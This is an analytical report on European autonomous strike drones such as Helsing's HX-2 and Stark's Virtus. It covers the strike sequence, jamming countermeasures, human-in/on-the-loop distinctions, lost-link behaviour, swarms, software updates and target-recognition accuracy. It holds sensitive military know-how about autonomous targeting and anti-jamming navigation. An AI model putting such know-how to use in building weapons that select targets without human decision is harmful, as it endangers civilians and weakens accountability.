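# Autonomous strike drones from European defence start-ups: human control, competition and accountability

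## What strike drones, autonomy and human control are

A strike drone is an uncrewed aircraft that attacks a target, usually by flying into it and exploding. The cheapest kind is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter that a pilot steers using live video from its nose camera. The largest are winged aircraft that carry explosives more than a thousand kilometres. A loitering munition is a strike drone that can wait over an area until a person assigns it a target or it selects one using its own sensors.

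Such weapons existed before the war in Ukraine, but that war made them common. Three former US defence officials, Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, put Ukraine's 2025 output of robotic and autonomous systems at an estimated four million in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*. Few of the drones Ukraine built in 2024 had much software for finding or hitting a target. That year it built about two million drones and began buying 10,000 with artificial intelligence (AI) on board, or one for every two hundred built, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. European firms now compete to supply drones that rely more on software to find and hit targets.

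### One strike, step by step

A strike has six steps: find, identify, decide, approach, hit and assess. CSIS interviewed Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, and their accounts allow a fair reconstruction of a strike.

A strike may begin with a reconnaissance drone such as the Vector, made by the German firm Quantum Systems. The Vector finds a vehicle, and its crew passes the position to the crew of a strike drone. The Vector carries no explosive in this role.

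The next step is to identify the vehicle. A person can do this from the video, and automatic target recognition software can do part of it. The software detects possible targets in sensor images, classifies each one as, for example, a vehicle, person or building, and follows it from frame to frame. CSIS put the working distance of such software at about one kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres in earlier versions, and at two kilometres in good conditions. Both armies set out inflatable tanks and dummy guns to fool both the software and people.

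The decision to strike and the approach to the target are easiest to follow in an FPV drone with the VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance module. The pilot flies to the area manually, using a video feed with an enlarged inset and a reading of signal quality. If the signal weakens, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone is through the jammed zone. The pilot then searches for the target, confirms it by eye and makes the decision to strike by pressing the lock-on. The software then flies the drone into the target, a function engineers call terminal guidance. If the target is a tank, the pilot can still adjust the drone's course towards thinner armour while the radio link lasts. Without the link, the drone will probably hit the tank, but not necessarily at its weak spot.

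Assessing the result of a strike requires another camera, because the drone's own is destroyed in the attack. In Ukraine's VEZHA video system, several operators can watch the same reconnaissance stream, log a destroyed vehicle and attach screenshots to a shared digital map.

Software may take over any of these steps without the others, and in no fixed order. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone, divides the work in nearly the opposite way to the FPV drone. It can fly parts of its route by itself, often on routes with more than a thousand waypoints, but CSIS found that an operator still flew most of the final approach by hand. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes a third pattern, seen at a training field. An American V-BAT scout photographed a parked car from all sides and sent the pictures to a cheap strike drone, the D4, whose software then found the car again. When rain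 on the lens sent the D4 off course for about 20 minutes, its operators let it recover without touching the controls.

| Step | FPV drone with VGI-9 | Lyutyi | D4 in the V-BAT test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Pilot, on live video | Analysts, before launch | V-BAT photographs a car the testers chose |
| Identify | Pilot, by eye | Analysts, from imagery and other intelligence | Software matches its camera picture to the photographs |
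| Decide | Pilot, at lock-on | Planners, before launch | Testers, before launch |
| Approach | Pilot, by hand | Software, for parts of a planned route | Software |
| Hit | Software | Operator, mostly by hand | Software (in the test, swoops over the car) |

Whether the drone is autonomous therefore has no single answer for any of the three. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) likewise described machine learning in drones as a set of separate tasks, such as navigation without satellite signals, target locking and homing. It noted that drones generally still needed an operator to identify a target or to retrain the software for new surroundings.

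### Why jamming moved functions on board

An FPV pilot depends on radio to send commands to the drone and receive video from it. Many drones also need satellite navigation. Jamming blocks these signals with noise, and spoofing replaces them with false ones.

According to CSIS, Russian units jam drones in two ways. Portable sets protect a valuable object within a radius of 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot's picture breaks up just before impact. Heavier equipment disrupts much larger areas, and a belt of electronic warfare about 60 kilometres deep lies along the border. The two problems led to different software. Terminal guidance is enough against the portable sets, because a pilot who locks on from a kilometre away needs no link for the last few hundred metres. To cross the wider belt, a drone has to find its own way, which it can do with optical navigation that compares the camera's view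 with stored satellite and terrain data.

Manufacturers struggled to keep up with the pace of change. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes an Estonian team whose carefully tuned device was obsolete within three months. The team's later product navigates optically, even when every radio and satellite link is jammed. The American firm Skydio sent Ukraine a drone that used fixed frequencies, and Russian jamming ruined its reputation there.

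Radio control has other problems besides enemy jamming. Hills and buildings block the signal, Ukrainian jammers disturb Ukrainian drones, and the picture can reach the pilot two or three seconds late, which is often too late to hit a moving vehicle. A guidance module deals with all of these problems, and the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells one for roughly $70, Kyiv Independent reported. According to Horowitz and colleagues, once a human has chosen the target, the company's TFL-1 carries on alone if the link fails.

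Jamming explains why software took over the approach and the hit, but it doesn't oblige an army to let software choose targets. Some units guide their drones through a fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed and lets the pilot watch until impact. The Vector's radio switches to a free frequency when someone jams the one in use. Manpower is probably a stronger reason to automate target selection. Russia outnumbers Ukraine by about three to one, and a pilot who has to look at every target can handle only a limited number of drones. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that full autonomy could multiply Ukraine's FPV force "by a factor of 100".

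### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and lawyers sort weapons by where the human stands relative to the attack.

- **In the loop:** the weapon attacks only after a person approves that attack. The FPV pilot who confirms a truck and presses the lock-on is in the loop.
- **On the loop:** the weapon acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The usual example is the close-in weapon system, an automatic gun that shoots at incoming missiles while an operator stands ready to cancel.
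- **Out of the loop:** the weapon acts by itself and nobody is in a position to stop it. A loitering munition that hunts for enemy radars with no link to its operator would be a case.

These labels describe human control at one moment in a strike, and that control can change before the drone hits. The FPV pilot is in the loop at lock-on, but ten seconds later, with the link jammed, nobody can call the drone back if a bus pulls up beside the truck. Contrary Research, an investor's research service, gives a top speed of 136 miles per hour for the HX-2, a strike drone made by the German firm Helsing. At that speed it covers a kilometre in about 16 seconds, which is long enough for a person on foot to cross a road.

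Supervision from on the loop is more fragile still, because it depends on the link. If jamming cuts the link, the supervisor can no longer intervene, and the drone follows its lost-link behaviour, which the makers or the crew have set in advance: turn back, come down, continue to the locked target, or look for another. Only the last of these replaces a target chosen by a person with one chosen by the machine.

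People also use the terms loosely. CSIS describes Ukrainian practice as human-in-the-loop because operators can override the autonomous functions, but the power to override is a veto, which places the operator on the loop. Contrary Research writes that a human remains "in or on the loop" for the HX-2's critical decisions, a phrase that covers two quite different arrangements. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complained that Pentagon officials and others keep citing a nonexistent US requirement for a human in the loop.

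### What makes a weapon autonomous

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The definition includes weapons with a person "on the loop", meaning an operator who supervises the weapon and can override it.

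The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes the law of armed conflict, uses nearly the same wording. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) explains that a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure things like heat, shape or movement, and the weapon strikes when the measurements fit a general "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of tank. The user does not choose the particular object and probably will not know when or where the weapon will strike. A weapon can work this way without AI, as a landmine does.

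The ICRC says explicitly that autonomy in navigation, or in locking on to a target that someone has already defined, is not enough to make a drone an autonomous weapon. By that standard, neither the Lyutyi nor the FPV drone with a VGI-9 is an autonomous weapon, however much of the flying the software does.

Attacking a particular truck that a person has chosen is different from attacking any truck of that kind, but newer software makes the difference harder to see. Early terminal guidance followed a patch of pixels, and a shadow or a row of trees could break the lock. The Fourth Law's later software recognises the target as a vehicle and finds it again after losing sight of it. The D4 in the training field used photographs to search for one particular car. In both cases a person had chosen the object. But a program that can find a truck again has most of the capability needed to find one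 that nobody pointed out, and if two similar trucks drive into the trees, the software may end up choosing between them. It would be hard to tell from a brochure which of these things a drone does.

Ukraine has no legal definition of "autonomous", and CSIS found that Ukrainians often use the word for any uncrewed machine, or for one with a single automatic function. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* holds that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning even in Washington, and states still disagree on how a treaty should define the term. This ambiguity makes it harder to judge how far autonomy has advanced. CSIS saw no full autonomy on the battlefield in early 2025. In July 2026, the newsletter Trench Art ran the headline *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* over a picture of an American-made Hornet about to hit a Russian van.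 That is good reason to think the CSIS judgement is out of date on how common such drones are, but calling the Hornet "autonomous" doesn't establish whether a person had selected the van.

### Three rules of the law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies to these weapons as it does to any others. Three of its rules come up often in the debate about them.

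- **Distinction:** attackers must tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at the former.
- **Proportionality:** nobody may launch an attack if the civilian harm to be expected from it would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- **Precautions:** attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, keep civilian harm low, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

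The rules apply to different steps of the strike. Distinction applies mostly to identifying the target, and requires more than recognition software usually provides. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told Kyiv Independent that the systems in use could tell a tank from a human, but that telling a soldier from a civilian remained an unsolved problem. Proportionality applies to the decision to strike, because somebody has to weigh the target's value at that moment against the danger to people nearby. The duty to take precautions continues until impact. A broken link does the most harm at this stage, because a commander who learns that the target is a school bus cannot intervene.

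According to the ICRC, humans must make these judgements. If the weapon is autonomous, they must do so before activating it, for every strike it might carry out, across the whole area and for as long as it is active.

### The firms, and the years 2021 to 2026

Five manufacturers appear again and again.

- **Helsing** (Munich, 2021) began with military AI software and now also builds the HX-2, a strike drone of about 12 kilograms.
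- **Stark** (Germany, 2024) makes the Virtus, a loitering munition that takes off vertically.
- **Quantum Systems** (near Munich, 2015) makes reconnaissance drones, above all the Vector.
- **Tekever** (Portugal, 2001) makes the AR3 and AR5 surveillance drones.
- **Rheinmetall** (Germany, 1889) is an old maker of guns, ammunition and armoured vehicles, and has added a loitering munition, the FV-014.

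The main dates are these.

- **March 2021:** a United Nations panel of experts on Libya issues a report that starts a long argument over whether drones have already attacked people without a human decision.
- **February and March 2022:** Russia launches its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Within weeks Quantum Systems is testing and supplying drones there, at first a handful and by early 2025 more than 500.
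- **January 2023:** the Pentagon revises its directive on autonomy in weapons.
- **December 2024:** near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, Ukrainian forces attack with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, though people steer the machines remotely. Helsing announces the HX-2 in the same month.
- **February 2025:** Helsing announces the production of 6,000 HX-2s for Ukraine.
- **October 2026:** in a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 states back a call to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons.
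- **November 2026:** before a treaty conference in Geneva, Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other groups warn of growing reports that armed forces are testing and deploying such weapons. The conference gives its expert group two more years, as the Turkish outlet Anews reported, and leaves open whether the result will bind anyone. December begins without a treaty on the subject.

The phrase "human control" has covered very different situations. The FPV pilot decides at lock-on, from a small and often grainy picture that may be seconds old. The Lyutyi's operator works from a plan of 15 to 20 pages, prepared by people he has never met. An investigator who wanted to review either decision would need the video, the plan and the software's log, and would first have to find out whether anyone had kept them. For each drone on sale, the evidence therefore has to show at which step a person decides,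 what information that person has, and whether anyone can check the decision afterwards.

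## What the makers say their drones do

Niklas Köhler, co-founder and co-chief executive of Helsing, described an HX-2 mission to journalists, from the first report of a target to the hit. UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status* gives his account in English. Köhler explained what Helsing designed the drone to do but declined to comment on its trials with the German and British armies.

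### The HX-2's mission

A mission starts with a target report, after some other system has found the target. The report gives the HX-2 coordinates and a short description, such as a main battle tank in position. The drone works the same way whatever the source of the report, but the source has some bearing on oversight, because the target may have been identified by a person who studied a video for ten minutes or suggested by software. Barone (2026), in *Helsing’s HX 2 simulator at Enforce Tac*, reports that the company presents Altra, its software for linking reconnaissance to strikes, as combining data from many sensors, recognising targets automatically and recommending attacks. An operator using Altra may therefore be accepting a target proposed by software before the drone takes off.

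The operator then gives the launch order. That decision belongs to the person alone, and it is the last one for some time.

Software flies the drone to the target area. To navigate without satellite signals, the HX-2 uses a downward-facing camera. Calibre Defence's *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK*, a report on a company briefing in July 2025, explains that the software continuously compares hundreds of terrain features with a digital map stored on board. This locates the drone but does not provide information about the target, because the stored map does not show vehicles that have recently arrived. Calibre Defence gives a range of 100 kilometres and a top speed of 220 kilometres per hour, which the drone reaches only in its final approach. A flight to full range therefore takes at least 27 minutes, and probably much longer, so the target report is at least that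 old when the drone arrives.

Over the target area, the software searches for an object that fits the description. This is the job of automatic target recognition, which in the HX-2 also takes the surroundings of an object into account, according to Calibre Defence. The software makes its most important selection here, because it determines which object the operator will look at. If the tank has gone and a decoy remains, or if two similar vehicles stand near the coordinates, the operator may see only one candidate. (How often such software gets it wrong is a matter for tests.)

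Next, the operator confirms that the object is the right one, or rejects it. Helsing's claims about human control depend mostly on this step, but UAS Vision describes it in only one sentence. It doesn't give the picture quality, the time available, or whether the operator can send the drone round for a second look, all of which affect how well operators check.

After confirmation, the drone attacks by itself. Köhler most stressed the last three seconds, in which an HX-2 at top speed covers about 180 metres. The software has only milliseconds to correct for the wind near the ground, the target's movement and the drone's own speed. No pilot could usefully take over at that point. Someone with a working link might still be able to call the attack off, though the published sequence includes no abort command.

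If terminal guidance loses sight of the tank, the software looks for the closest match when the view clears. Helsing calls this re-identification. As with The Fourth Law's software, the match could be a similar vehicle nearby.

A drone that works this way has a person in the loop. Helsing's own terms are less consistent. UAS Vision reports that the company sees the HX-2 as a weapon with an operator on the loop. Calibre Defence reported a commitment to a "human-in-the-loop" in July 2025, and Barone found the same label at Enforce Tac 2026, a security trade fair in Nuremberg. The simplest explanation is that Helsing uses the terms loosely, and that the operator supervises the flight and the search and approves the attack. But the drone may also have more than one way of working. Barone writes that a simulator for HX-2 operators, which Helsing showed at the fair, offers several autonomy modes,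 from highly assisted to more manual.

### When the link fails

Helsing says on its product page, *HX-2*, that the drone is immune to electronic warfare because it can search for, re-identify and engage targets without a signal or a continuous data connection. It also says that a human operator "stays in or on the loop for all critical decisions". Without a signal, nobody can confirm a target, watch the drone or stop it. The two claims are therefore compatible only if every critical decision comes before the link fails, and Helsing doesn't define "critical decision" on the page.

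Suppose first that the operator confirms a particular tank before jamming cuts the link. The drone carries on to that tank, finding it again if it slips out of view. A person has chosen the target, but as with an FPV drone after lock-on, nobody can abort the attack once the link is lost. This period without control is short, about 15 seconds from a kilometre away, though it is longer if the drone has to look for the tank again.

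The alternative is pre-authorisation, in which the operator approves a type of target in a certain area before launch, such as any tank within a kilometre of a crossroads. Even if the drone loses contact early in the flight, it still searches, picks a tank and attacks. Because the software chooses the specific target, the drone is an autonomous weapon under both the Pentagon's and the ICRC's definitions. The operator cannot abort the attack after the link fails, which could be half an hour before the hit. If the tank's crew surrendered in the meantime, or a family sheltered next to it, the drone would still attack.

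An intermediate case may be the hardest to classify. A reconnaissance crew has seen a particular tank, and the operator launches an HX-2 against it. The link fails on the way, and the drone finds a tank close to the reported position and attacks without the operator's confirmation. A person chose the target, but only software has judged that this is the same tank. The ICRC's definition of autonomy excludes locking on to a target that someone has already defined. It is debatable whether a half-hour-old report with coordinates defines a target well enough. The operator has as little chance to abort as under pre-authorisation.

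Helsing's public statements mostly fit the first reading. "Re-identify" implies that someone identified the target before. Calibre Defence describes a terminal guidance function that hits the target even if the data link breaks, and reports that the decision to attack stays with humans. "Search" fits less well, because in Köhler's sequence the search comes before the confirmation. Rozouvan took the company's information in the wider sense in *Helsing to mass-produce AI-enabled HX-2 UAV in UK*, a December 2024 report for the defence publisher Janes. She wrote that the drone would still be able to search for, identify and engage targets if it lost its connection to the operator.

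Even if the HX-2 can do this, its makers or crew could set it to turn away if the link fails before anyone has confirmed a target. Which of the readings is correct depends on this setting, called the lost-link behaviour, which the product page does not describe.

### Why Ukraine reportedly wanted recognition switched off

On 9 July 2025, Simon Brünjes, Helsing's vice-president of sales, listed the drone's AI functions for journalists in Munich. Fiorenza's *Ukraine conflict* reports that the list included automatic target recognition, but that Brünjes said Ukraine, a buyer, would not use this function, to avoid hitting civilian targets such as kindergartens.

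If recognition is off, a person has to find the target on the video, which requires a link to the drone. The HX-2 would still navigate through jamming and hit a target that the operator had locked, but it could not search for targets by itself. Ukraine would then have bought a drone with less autonomy than the one described on the product page.

Software that looks for tanks should rarely mistake a kindergarten for one, so Brünjes may have meant the example to stand for recognition errors in general. Better recognition would not remove a second danger. The software may correctly identify an armoured vehicle parked beside a kindergarten, but that doesn't settle whether attacking it would be proportionate.

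Brünjes's remark is limited evidence on its own, because Brünjes was speaking for a customer about a drone that was still going through qualification in Ukraine. Eight months later, Barone reported the company's statement that Ukrainian forces had used its software for target recognition, among other things. Both may be true, since software can mark objects on an operator's screen without sending the drone into a dive. The later statement may also refer to the HF-1, an earlier strike drone in Ukraine for which Helsing supplies the software, or the Ukrainians may have changed their minds.

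### Stark's drones, and Rheinmetall's

Stark's Virtus works broadly like the HX-2. According to Forces News' *Enemy armour gets a Stark warning from long-range Virtus drone*, the operator plots a route with waypoints and tells the drone what to look for. When a likely target appears, the operator commands the drone to attack or abort. The explicit abort option is an improvement on the published HX-2 sequence, but the command still needs a link. As with the HX-2, it is unclear how this requirement fits with the drone's reported abilities. NextGenDefense says the Virtus can identify, track and engage targets in "electronically contested environments", but does not say who approves the attack there.

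According to United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, the Virtus can fly back and land by itself if nobody identifies a target. Stark advertises the landing mainly as a way for the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, to reuse the drone in training. It also matters for control, because the drone can return without striking if the operator rejects the target or no confirmation arrives. A crew whose drone will be lost either way has some incentive to find something to hit before the battery runs out.

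In June 2026, Stark added the Gambit, a folding quadcopter that one soldier can carry. The strike version flies up to 25 kilometres. DroneXL, a trade site, writes that human-in-the-loop control and a fuze built to a NATO standard let an operator abort the mission and recover the drone at its launch point. Buyers can also order the Gambit with a fibre-optic cable in place of the radio. This may be the strongest arrangement for human control in any of these catalogues, because it doesn't depend on a promise about software. As long as the cable holds, the operator can see the drone's video and abort. Even with the cable, aborting is harder once the drone is diving. The Gambit dives at 120 kilometres per hour, so it travels about 33 metres in the second or so that an operator who notices a child near the target needs just to react.

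Rheinmetall took another route into this market, through a partnership with UVision to sell that firm's loitering munitions, chiefly in Europe. *Drohnen von Rheinmetall* (Enders, 2026), an article for a German institute critical of armament, recalls the reports of autumn 2025 that Rheinmetall would get a German order alongside Helsing and Stark, which surprised many observers. The order shows that the government wants a third supplier, but it doesn't settle who confirms the target for the FV-014, Rheinmetall's own loitering munition, or what happens if the link fails first. Readings of the HX-2 differ on the same two points. A buyer can't assume that the FV-014 works the same way as its two competitors just because all three compete for the same role.

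### One operator, several drones

Helsing and Stark both offer swarms, which are groups of drones that coordinate through software. When Helsing (2024) launched the HX-2, it said that one human operator could control a swarm of the drones running its Altra software. In the same statement, co-founder Gundbert Scherf promised autonomy "while retaining full human control and oversight". Stark's command software, Minerva, also lets one operator manage several drones at once, according to Litnarovych in *Ukraine Unleashes German Cutting-Edge Virtus Drone, Hitting Russian Target in Debut Strike*.

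The commercial reason is that pilots are scarce and drones are cheap. When Helsing and the Danish software firm Systematic announced a partnership in September 2025, Scherf gave the aim as "less operators and more drones" (Janes, 2025). Helsing also promised "quicker decisions" in the announcement (Breaking Defense, 2025). The Bundeswehr has tested swarms with the Virtus, Minerva and the Vector reconnaissance drone. Stark says the trials were meant to greatly reduce the time between detecting a target and engaging it, with an operational capability due by 2027.

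The partners say that linking Altra to Systematic's command software makes missions ten times faster. They compared this with a single operator who flies one drone and reviews the pictures after the mission. That is a slow way to work, and FPV crews in Ukraine watch live video instead. Helsing also gave Barone a tenfold figure for Altra as a "force multiplier", which Barone noted is difficult to verify independently from open sources.

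The more drones an operator controls at once, the less time there is to confirm each target. DroneXL describes another new Stark weapon, the tube-launched Cascade, as built to fire in salvos and overwhelm air defences by approaching from several sides at once. If ten drones in a salvo find possible targets within the same minute, one operator has six seconds for each. The operator could hold some drones back, but they would no longer arrive together. The operator could also approve a list of targets in one go, or set rules beforehand and let the software apply them.

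Stark's marketing leans towards rules set beforehand. Stark's *MINERVA* describes operators who "define mission behavior" for fleets of uncrewed systems, while the software keeps the mission going under jamming. Defining behaviour is a human decision, and can be a careful one, but operators make it earlier than they would confirm a target, and for a whole class of situations they have not yet seen. "One operator controls the swarm" would fairly describe either this arrangement or one in which the operator confirms targets, so a buyer would need to ask how many separate approvals a salvo of ten requires.

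### CONTRA

On 26 October 2026, Helsing presented CONTRA in Berlin, an air defence system in which software takes on still more of the decision. It combines radars, cameras, acoustic sensors and weapons under Altra. Helsing claims that it can detect and engage hundreds or thousands of drones and missiles at once. In *Helsing Developed the Contra Autonomous AI-Controlled Air Defense System*, a report on the presentation for the Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi, Safronov (2026) writes that the system "autonomously decides on target interception while maintaining human oversight".

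Its two new interceptors are the jet-powered AD-1 Inferno, which flies at more than 700 kilometres per hour, and the faster, rocket-powered AD-2 Ambush. Linnemann (2026), in *CONTRA*, reports Scherf as saying that the software can assign interceptors to new targets when attackers change their approach, and that an interceptor that misses can turn round and try again. At 700 kilometres per hour, the AD-1 covers 20 kilometres in about 100 seconds. If 500 drones came in during that time, a person who had to approve each interception would have to approve five every second. A person therefore could not confirm each interception in a raid of the size that Helsing advertises, and could only set priorities, switch the system to automatic, and intervene if something looked wrong.

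Many people who object to autonomous strike drones would probably accept that. The targets are machines in flight, so the difficult judgement about who is a civilian rarely comes up, and a delay can lead to deaths on the ground. The remaining risks are falling debris and hitting a crewed aircraft that strays into the defended airspace. The AD-1 may also give the supervisor more time to decide. It takes off as soon as the system detects a threat but, unlike the AD-2 rocket, it can wait in the air before anybody commits to an interception.

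Helsing's language about human control nevertheless seems stronger than the design allows. *Helsing calcula que Rusia fabrica 4.000 drones a reacción al mes* (OKdiario, 2026) reports that CONTRA decides on attacks by itself, under what Helsing calls meaningful human control. That standard is disputed in the treaty debate, and a firm doesn't meet it just by using the phrase. In the same material, Helsing promises that CONTRA keeps working when links are cut and nodes are lost. If the supervisor's node is lost, control can only consist of the permissions the supervisor gave earlier. The German defence ministry accepts a similar arrangement for ships. *Autonome Waffen* (Eckert, 2026) cites the ministry's example of a defensive system that, after a single human authorisation, fights off incoming missiles, drones and attack boats by itself. Attack boats can have people on board, so the system's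 targets may include people as well as machines.

CONTRA also matters for strike drones because, Safronov reports, it can direct the HX-2, which Helsing sells for use against artillery and armoured vehicles. Scherf said that such drones should become part of a system like CONTRA, but he was vague about their exact role. The same platform, Altra, would then run weapons against both missiles and ground targets. Approving strikes on a whole group of targets at once is defensible when the targets are incoming missiles, but much harder to justify when they are vehicles on a road. The buyer would want to know what stops an operator from using the same setting for both.

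### Autonomy after the sale

Helsing lists over-the-air software updates first among the HX-2's features, for adapting to new threats and tactics. Stark has designed the Cascade for the same kind of updates, and its *MASS PRECISION STRIKES* calls the Virtus "software-defined". Drones need such updates because jamming methods in Ukraine change within months, but the updates can also change what a drone does without human involvement.

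Köhler sees no particular need to improve the airframe. He expects the gains to come from the control program, which Helsing trains mostly in simulation. He said that a program needs 3,000 to 4,000 test flights before it flies accurately in all kinds of conditions. Helsing has used up about 30 drones a week for two years, and the data from those flights feed the simulator. A software update can change how drones already in storage behave, with no visible change to them.

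Some updates would not change the operator's role. Köhler wants the HX-2 to find a tank's weakest point and choose its angle of approach accordingly, but the operator would still have approved the tank. Another idea, which engineers would class as an accuracy improvement, would lengthen the time in which the drone acts alone. If the tank's crew fires smoke to hide, today's drone would probably miss. A future one might break off, wait for the smoke to clear and attack again. By the time it hit, the operator's confirmation would be older, and people might have run to the vehicle. If the link had also failed, nobody could withdraw the approval.

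Letting the AI decide to attack would be the largest change, and may be the easiest to make. Calibre Defence reports that this would be entirely feasible technically for Helsing, but that the company refrains for ethical reasons and because Western armed forces demand a human in the loop. If so, a later version of the software could make the operator's confirmation optional. An army could test a drone that always requires confirmation, buy several thousand, and two years later have drones that require it only while the link is up. Nothing in the published statements suggests that Helsing or Stark plans this, but inspecting a drone at purchase can't rule it out.

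Updates can also reduce autonomy. As Brünjes described it, the Ukrainian decision on target recognition was to turn a function off. Customers may also end up with different versions. The HX-2 uses the same software as the HF-1, which Helsing keeps revising based on experience in Ukraine. A change that makes sense for an army under attack could reach an army at peace in the next release, unless that army checks what the release contains. A weapons review, the legal check before a weapon enters use, covers only the version of the software that the reviewers saw.

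### How far a maker's word goes

The statements are decent evidence of what a company has designed and what it wants buyers to believe. They are most convincing when they weaken the sales pitch. Köhler had no commercial reason to say that smoke can defeat a drone his company calls immune to electronic warfare. Brünjes had little to gain from telling journalists that Ukraine would leave a main selling point switched off. The claim that full autonomy is technically feasible is more ambiguous, because it also advertises the software's capabilities.

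The makers' claims about performance are much less reliable. Helsing showed CONTRA before it had published any flight tests of the two interceptors, and StartupCafe's *Combate SIMULTAN mii de drone și rachete* (2026) points out that nobody has publicly demonstrated an interception on the scale of thousands. Helsing has nonetheless signed a contract to supply the system. The strike drones do have trial and combat records, which show hit rates and missing functions that do not appear in any brochure.

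The promises on human control are probably sincere. Helsing describes an internal process in which any employee can challenge its ethical decisions, including the choice of customer countries. But the army sets the mode, writes the orders and decides how many drones one person supervises. Helsing's promise of a human "in or on the loop for all critical decisions" is also so broad that the company could keep it with an operator who approves each tank, or with one who approves a square on the map and loses contact with the drone five minutes later. A buyer who wants an operator to approve each target would have to put that in the contract, along with what the drone does when it loses contact and a right to refuse updates that change either.

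## Tests of target-recognition software

When an HX-2 reaches the target area, its software picks the object that the operator will look at. How often it picks the wrong one depends on the recognition model. The drone makers have not published their models or training images, but in 2025 and 2026 researchers published a fair number of results from tests of other models on similar pictures.

### What the software puts on the screen

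A recognition model takes an image and returns a list of detections, each with a location (usually a rectangle around the object), a class such as "tank" or "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) distinguishes detection, which is finding an object, from classification, which is identifying what it is. A model can be good at one and bad at the other.

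The confidence score may not match the probability that a detection is correct. Engineers call a model calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the detections it scores at 0.8 are correct. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), calibration often breaks down when new images differ from the training images, and the model may then give high scores to wrong detections. An operator who learned on a training ground that 0.9 means "almost certainly a tank" could badly misjudge a detection with the same score in another country.

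Somebody also has to choose a threshold. The software shows the detections that score above it and drops the rest. A low threshold brings up more of the real tanks, along with more tractors. A high threshold removes the tractors and some of the tanks. Two measures describe this trade-off:

- **Recall** is the share of the real tanks that the software finds.
- **Precision** is the share of the software's alarms that are correct.

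Suppose a drone passes over 500 vehicles, of which 10 are tanks. The software finds 95% of the tanks and wrongly flags 2% of the other 490 vehicles. On average it raises 9.5 true alarms and 9.8 false ones. Although both rates sound excellent, about half the alarms are wrong because other vehicles outnumber tanks by 49 to one. If only two of the 500 vehicles were tanks, about five alarms in six would be wrong. With a higher detection threshold, the software might wrongly flag only 0.5% of the other vehicles and still find 80% of the ten tanks. It would then raise an average of 8 true alarms and about 2.5 false ones, and miss two tanks.

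Precision measured on test pictures full of tanks is a poor guide to precision on a road where tanks are rare. The right detection threshold also depends on whom the errors would harm. A commander under attack may accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer tanks, but those false alarms endanger the people in other vehicles. The operator then has to catch them, and experiments on supervision can test how reliably people do so.

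Most studies report average precision (AP), which combines precision and recall across all confidence thresholds into one number from 0 to 100. A detection counts as correct only if its rectangle overlaps enough with one that a person drew. AP50 requires an overlap of at least 50%, while a stricter version averages the results for required overlaps from 50% to 95%. An AP of 30 doesn't mean the software finds 30% of the vehicles, and scores from different datasets are not directly comparable.

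### Military vehicles, new places and new heights

The published test closest to a European army's needs comes from STORE, a European Defence Fund project. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) compares eight families of publicly available models on 3,316 video frames of people, cars, tanks and other military vehicles. The team included engineers from Rheinmetall, Hensoldt and Kongsberg. The project keeps its images private, so none of the models could have been trained on them.

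The best model reached an AP50 of 29.3 over all frames. On frames filmed from the air, no model scored above 18.7 without extra training. Training on VisDrone, a set of civilian drone pictures from Chinese cities, raised the best score to 27.1. Small objects seen from the air (under 32 by 32 pixels) were the hardest, and no model reached 10 on the stricter measure.

These figures somewhat understate how useful the software would be to a soldier. Some rectangles left out a tank's gun barrel, which lowers the score even though the model found the tank. None of the models had trained on military data, and Liezenga and colleagues concluded that such training is still crucial. A company with years of footage from Ukraine should do considerably better. But the difficulty with small objects matters for any strike drone. In the image from a camera with a 60-degree view and 1,920 pixels across, a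 seven-metre tank one kilometre away would be about 12 pixels long. A zoom lens would enlarge the tank in the image but reduce the area the camera covers.

Target-recognition software also has to work in places missing from its training data. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), a study by Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army's research laboratory, describes four detectors that were trained on aerial photographs of cars in New Zealand and tested on photographs from Utah. They scored between 53 and 63 on AP50, a measure of detection accuracy. The researchers then generated artificial pictures of Utah for further training, and the best detector reached 75.4. Because the targets were ordinary cars in both places, at least part of the initial shortfall came from unfamiliar surroundings and photography.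 The team used software to label the artificial pictures, and no single threshold for this labelling worked best across the datasets.

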